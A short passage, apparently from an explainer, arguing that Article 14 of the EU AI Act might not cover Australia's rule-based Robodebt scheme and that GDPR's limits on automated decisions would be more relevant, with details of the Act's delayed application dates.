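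Article 14 might not have covered Robodebt. The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Dividing a year's pay by 26 is such a rule. The EU's data protection law would be more relevant, because it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, however simple the software.

Article 14 is also not yet in force for these systems. It was due to apply to uses such as benefits decisions from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.
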